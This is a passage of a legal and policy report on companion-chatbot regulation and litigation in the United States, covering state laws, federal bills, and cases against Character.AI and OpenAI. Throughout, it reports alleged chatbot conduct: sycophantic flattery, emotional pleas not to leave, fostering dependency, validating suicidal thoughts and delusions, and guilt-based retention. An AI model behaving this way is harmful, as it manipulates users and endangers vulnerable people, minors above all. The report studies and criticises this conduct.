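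A law that relied on how a product is marketed would miss many people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a 2025 survey of British teenagers, 79% had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT, at 78%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. A six-month study also found that people often started with practical tasks and gradually moved to more intimate conversations.

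But the report also shows that companion apps can be more dangerous. In a test with simulated teenage health crises, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companions. General chatbots referred the user to a specific source of help 73% of the time, compared with 11% for companions. This supports covering both kinds of product, but not necessarily with identical rules.

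Virginia's report suggests exempting chatbots that have proven safeguards or whose design limits the risk, such as those that keep no memory between conversations. A supermarket's recipe assistant could then be exempt because of how it works, regardless of how the supermarket advertised it.

The report also recommends protections for adults. Companies would have to offer a default model with limited sycophancy, remind all users every two hours to take a break, and let them leave without manipulation. Adults could still choose a more intimate model after creating an account. This would leave the final choice to users, as would the EU's proposed off switch for addictive features.

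One of the Virginia bills would have gone further by requiring companies to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. As in China, companies could have done this only by analysing private conversations.

### The stricter laws of 2026

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most of the twelve require reasonable measures to protect minors from emotional manipulation and from techniques that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. Other states have therefore enacted the kind of limit on engagement techniques that California dropped from SB 243, though mainly for children.

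Washington's law bans "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, gives the example in *A view from DC* of a chatbot that presents gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. The rule is narrow, but a single transcript could show that a chatbot had broken it. Companies must also stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Injured users will be able to sue in both states, as they can in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

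Connecticut's law bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Since language models are unpredictable, a cautious company might conclude that it could not offer a companion to minors at all.

California's 2026 law, Adam's Law (SB 1119), passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed that state's second law on 28 October. The table compares the two laws using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

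| Rule for under-18s | California's Adam's Law | New York's second law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise that is excessive for the context | Ban on "flattery or sycophancy" |
| Pleas to stay | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | Ban on emotional appeals |
| Dependency | Reasonable measures against encouraging reliance for emotional support | Ban on implying a personal relationship |
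| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and some other uses | No use of personal information from earlier sessions |
| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Chatbots covered | Those that meet SB 243's definition | Almost all chatbots that generate their own replies |
| Start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot an essay that dates the French Revolution to 1848, and the chatbot calls it superb. Under California's law, the company could defend itself over this excessive praise by showing that it had tested for flattery and trained the model to avoid it. New York's law does not mention reasonable measures, so the company might be liable for the reply itself.

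The two laws also differ over agreement without praise. If a girl asks whether to stop speaking to her sister and the chatbot says yes, it has not obviously praised or flattered her, but the reply could still be sycophantic. New York's wording therefore fits this case better. Neither law provides a way to tell sycophancy from agreement with a child who is right.

New York's rules are broad in other ways. Under-18s may not use a chatbot that presents itself as a fictional human character, which would seem to prevent a student from studying for an English exam by questioning a chatbot playing Macbeth. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write regulations to clarify this, but companies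 have only two months between the signing and the start date.

New York's memory rule could be dangerous. The law bars the use of information about a minor's health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session, and its text has no exception for safety. In an earlier example, a 14-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks to be left alone on Tuesday. California's law would let the chatbot use Monday's conversation to protect her.

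California's time limits are much stronger than a reminder, but they apply to each company separately, so a child who had used up two hours on one app could open another company's. If ChatGPT counts as a companion, the limit would include homework, and two hours of revision would leave no time for other uses unless a parent changed the setting.

California's change of rules may also leave a gap in protection. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect, but its own protections start six months later. During those six months, state law may not require companies to remind a child to take a break.

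### Enforcement and protection for adults

Adam's Law requires companies to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. An update counts as substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot performs. A Californian prosecutor could argue that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 met this test, since users noticed the difference within days. Companies with revenue of at least $500 million must also have an independent audit by 2029. Smaller companies, probably including the makers of most companion apps, are exempt from the audit until 2032 but must still follow the rules on flattery, memory and time.

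Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the second law. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

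Earlier drafts of Adam's Law would have given companies a general duty to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages, according to successive summaries by CalMatters (2026). The legislature removed both provisions. The general duty resembled the duty of care that Fraser and colleagues recommend, but it covered only children.

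Both 2026 laws are meant to protect children, but they could also affect adults. In New York, a company must use an approved age check before it offers the banned features to anyone, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The woman who asked about her brother would therefore have had some protection until she completed a check showing that she was 40. After that, the law would not have limited how much the chatbot flattered her. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives all users the children's protections, but these include a two-hour daily limit that few companies are likely to impose on paying adults.

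### The case against age checks and a patchwork of laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks states are repeating the mistakes of social media regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks for all users inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose also opposes time limits and advises lawmakers not to make sycophancy a scapegoat.

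Ambrose would instead let parents set a "child flag" on a phone or computer, which would tell apps and websites that the user is under age. Parents would have to do this only once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age. But children would have no protection if their parents did not know about the flag or never turned it on, and they could also borrow an adult's device.

California's system partly addresses the privacy objection. A chatbot company can request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, so it does not have to collect identity documents itself. New York requires companies to delete the information they collect for age checks and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These rules reduce the privacy risk, but adults who want the restricted features in New York must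 still go through a check.

Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce inconsistent rules that make compliance harder without protecting children. The rules do differ, so a company could need separate rules on memory for New York and California. A large developer might apply the strictest version everywhere, but a small one might leave some states or stop serving minors. But differences between states could help researchers learn which rules work, particularly if companies had to publish comparable data.

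Virginia's report accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, which supports some of Ambrose's caution. But it concludes that, with social media, waiting for conclusive evidence and relying on voluntary promises left users unprotected for years. It also found that some parental controls, which Ambrose favours, do not work well for parents.

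### Congress and the attempt to restrain the states

A federal law could replace the patchwork with a single set of rules, but Congress has not passed one on chatbots. Virginia's report lists several proposals:

- The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify ages.
- The SAFE BOTs Act would require companies to tell minors that a chatbot is not human and remind them to take a break after three hours. It would also fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health.
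- The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, includes similar notices and reminders. It is unrelated to the EU proposal with the same initials.

Ambrose also describes a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

The federal SAFE BOTs Act would also pre-empt state law, so states could no longer have their own laws on the matters it covers. That would clearly threaten the three-hour reminders. A court would have to decide whether the matters covered included flattery and simulated relationships, which the bill does not address. If they did, children in New York could lose a ban on sycophancy and get only a break reminder in return.

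President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free speech grounds, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety* notes that an executive order does not have the same power to override state law as an act of Congress. The order can still discourage states from legislating.

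The order exempts child safety protections, and Virginia's report says that several states focused on minors for this reason. These laws may therefore neglect adults partly because of federal politics and partly because of the belief that children need more protection. A state that adopted Virginia's proposals for adults would take a greater legal and financial risk than one that limited the same rules to under-18s.

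## Character.AI, OpenAI and the American courts

No federal law requires chatbot companies to test how their products treat users, but people injured by a product can sue its maker. Since 2024, families and former users have brought dozens of cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. The cases rely mainly on state laws about defective products, negligence and unfair business practices. These laws apply to general assistants as well as companion apps, and to adults as well as children. They don't list forbidden content, so in principle they can cover flattery, manipulation and addictive design. But someone usually has to suffer serious harm first, and no jury appears to have decided a chatbot case as of early December 2026.

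### What a claimant has to prove

The rules vary between states, but most of the chatbot cases use some combination of four claims.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Likely dispute over a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe and caused an injury, even if the company was careful | Whether the chatbot is a product, and whether its words are part of the design |
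| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Whether the user or a parent would have acted on a warning |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused harm | What a reasonable chatbot company would have done |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly, and this caused a loss | Which statement or feature caused the loss |

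In California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, a claimant can prove defective design in two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

If a companion app pleaded with the widower every night until he stopped sleeping and had a breakdown, his lawyers could argue that a safer design was practical. They could cite De Freitas's audit, in which the wellbeing app Flourish never used a manipulative farewell. The woman who asked ChatGPT about her brother in April 2025 would almost certainly lose a lawsuit, because courts rarely award damages for a broken relationship without physical injury or severe emotional distress.

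Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes two cases in which the courts asked whether a particular feature worked like something product law already assesses, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard. They did not try to settle whether software in general is a product. The guide adds that even a company that eventually wins can have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments first. This gives users in American courts a considerable advantage over users relying on European and British rules, who struggle to get this kind of evidence.

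### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The facts below are her allegations, as set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The judge had to assume they were true at that stage of the case, and no court ever tested them.

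Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to her. His mother said he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took his phone away, but he found it five days later and exchanged affectionate messages with the character shortly before he died.

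Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product. Judge Anne Conway noted in May 2025 that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. One court had refused to apply strict liability to the text of Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person blamed its distracting design for a car crash. Judge Conway took the same approach and allowed the product claims to proceed, as long as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

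Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. It comes from training, which makes it resemble a design defect, but it shows only in what the chatbot writes. A claimant could reply that the judge listed mannerisms among the design choices, and that a mannerism such as a stutter also shows only in the text. The company's best answer would be that agreeing with somebody, unlike stuttering, expresses an opinion.

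The judge also found that Character.AI had a duty to take precautions, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She allowed a claim for failure to warn, since Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. She allowed a claim for deceptive practices too, based on characters that insisted they were real people. She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because their conduct was not directed at her.

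In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so the court never decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The defendants in *Garcia* mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the companies relied on users' right to receive what it writes. Judge Conway let them assert that right, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to.

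Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage, so she could have changed her mind later. The companies had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model communicate anyone's ideas. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has really made an expressive choice if a platform leaves the choice to an AI model.

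Free speech advocates think she got this wrong. A case summary by the civil liberties group FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. An article from the think tank AEI warns that a final ruling against protection would deter companies from developing generative AI. The critics have a good point about listeners. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the case for open borders has an interest in reading the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it, and a government that could suppress such answers would have a lot of power over political debate.

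But calling the output speech would not settle the cases, since courts punish fraud even though it consists of words. Chatbots also differ from novels and games, which are the same for every buyer, because they write each reply for one person, who may have just described a crisis. Speech protection would probably matter least for age checks and notifications, which have little to do with any message. It would probably matter most for sycophancy, because a court that ordered a company to make its chatbot agree less would be regulating what the chatbot writes. The stricter state laws on flattery could face the same challenge. *Garcia* settled before any appeal court ruled on the question.

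### Section 230 and the chatbot's own words

For nearly 30 years, American internet companies have relied on a different defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a man posts a threat on Facebook, his victim can sue him but generally not Meta.

This immunity fits a chatbot poorly, because no third party wrote the reply. Under the Act, anyone responsible even in part for creating information counts as its provider, and OpenAI trained the model that generated the reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling, that the immunity would not protect text that AI generates.

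A company has better arguments when its chatbot quotes a website, and so passes on somebody else's information, or when one user talks to a character shaped by another user's instructions. It could also argue that a model only rearranges the text it learned from, but that would be hard to defend for a message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", written for one user at one moment.

The UK's Online Safety Act largely leaves out private chatbot replies because no other user shared them. In the United States, a chatbot company is easier to sue than a social network for the same reason.

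### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from lawyers for the family. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of California's unfair competition law.

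The Raines also say that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use the same technology for these conversations. If true, this would help show that a safer design was available. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

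Later complaints attack sycophancy and engagement more directly. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes a group of them as accusing OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and addictive chatbot. Many of the people involved were adults:

- The family of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)).
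- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His mother's estate is suing separately.
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering (Tech Justice Law (2026)).
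- An anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her friends and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)).

The claims about delusions come closest to a test of sycophancy, because the alleged fault is that the chatbot agreed. They differ from the example of the woman with the brother because the law recognises the harm when a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his mother is spying on him and he kills her. OpenAI's admission that the April 2025 update had validated doubts and fuelled anger could help claimants whose conversations took place during the few days it was live. Other claimants would need different evidence about the version they used.

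Claims by people who never used the chatbot are harder to win. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In February 2026, a California court brought twelve of the cases together before one judge (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). Swift expects the litigation to last for years. The federal case over Soelberg's own death is proceeding separately, after a judge refused in April to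 pause it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

### The social media addiction verdicts

The best indication of how a jury might react comes from a social media case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that fostered addictive use. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded the claimant, Kaley G.M., $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. The jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

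Kaley, who was 20, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay instead of other people's posts, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl had earlier held that Section 230 immunity applies only if a claimant seeks to make a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist, Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*.

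Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was about protecting children from predators and has less to do with compulsive use. There are also limits on who can claim. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeal court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts.

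As with the EU's case against TikTok, the reasoning would apply more easily to a chatbot's notifications and daily streaks than to flattery. A company that knew from its own data that such features kept teenagers up at night would have to explain to a jury why it kept them. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and a successful appeal could remove much of its influence. Still, this case was the first of thousands of similar claims to reach a jury, and companies that expect many more trials have reason to change their products before all the cases are decided.

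### The difficulty of proving causation

Meta said after the trial that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). But the jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only cause. Defendants will keep looking for other causes. Before the next trials, for example, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

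The question is fair, though it may be painful for families. As in the studies of heavy use, a long record of dark conversations does not show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. We can also learn little about one person in a crisis from average effects in experiments on volunteers. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's decision to end their life.

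Chat logs help claimants more than most evidence does. A court can read what the chatbot wrote and when, and compare it with changes in the person's life. In one of the October 2026 lawsuits, Tech Justice Law says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports that, the usual alternative explanations would be weaker. But even a complete log cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

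Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet litigation, is sceptical about the whole approach. His *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early victories such as *Garcia* may give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Lawsuits look unlikely to put OpenAI out of business, though that seems more realistic for a small company.

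### The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for an injured person to sue, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The ban could cover a chatbot's design without any new law, and it protects adults as well as children.

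In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they test for harm, make money from engagement and develop their characters. The inquiry is a study and involves no accusation of lawbreaking, although the answers could lead to a case. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published its findings or penalised a company for a chatbot's flattery or emotional pressure.

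The Federal Trade Commission has acted against manipulative design elsewhere. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A companion app that used guilt to stop customers from cancelling would be a fairly close parallel. An app that only kept them talking would be harder to challenge, as it would be under British and EU consumer law.

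States have similar powers. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, accusing it of subjecting residents to an "uncontrolled experiment", as Phillips reports. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 on different grounds, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, following cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

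### What Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. Creditors with security over its assets are paid first, and people with unpaid injury claims have to share what remains with the other creditors. A buyer can often take over the business without taking on its past liabilities.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Disney was to make an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hire many of its staff. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Five awards the size of Kaley's would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for other creditors.

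Much of Character.AI's value had already left the company. Garcia's complaint says that Google agreed in 2024 to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's model, and rehired its founders. Claimants also sue richer companies partly because a family that won against Character.AI alone could collect very little. Judge Conway let the claim that Google had assisted Character.AI proceed, because Google had allegedly supplied specialised computing services and worked closely with the company.

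Bankruptcy does not necessarily end the design that people complained about, either. Character.AI says that its service will keep running and that adults' data will move to the buyer, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale of users' chats. The buyer could use those chats to continue the chatbots' relationships with users while the old company dealt with the claims.

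### The argument for a statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses the case to argue that Congress should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, which would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products and publish the results. The group says that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon and that companies have a strong incentive to increase use. It cites leaked documents about Meta training chatbots to message users first in order to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

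Negligence law already includes a duty of care, so a statute would mainly change when the duty applies and who can enforce it. A regulator could act on a bad test result before anyone was hurt, whereas a court normally needs an injured claimant. The statute would also settle whether a company owes its users a duty, which claimants now have to argue in each state, and it would apply while the company still had money to spend on safety.

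In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) adds that companies should not define safety for themselves. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, compares chatbots with food. EU law defines what food is safe, and public authorities take samples to check. Since chats are private, an audit that relied on users to donate their conversations would be slow, so inspectors would need access to the company's records.

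A duty that required a chatbot to flatter less would still raise free speech questions, and a company unsure of the standard might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all. That could leave a lonely teenager with only a hotline number at 2am. A statute could reduce this risk by protecting companies that had tested their products properly and acted on the results, but the tests would have to measure slow harms such as dependency, which researchers are only beginning to do. The group's proposal also covers only minors, so the duty would not have applied to Shamblin, who was 23.
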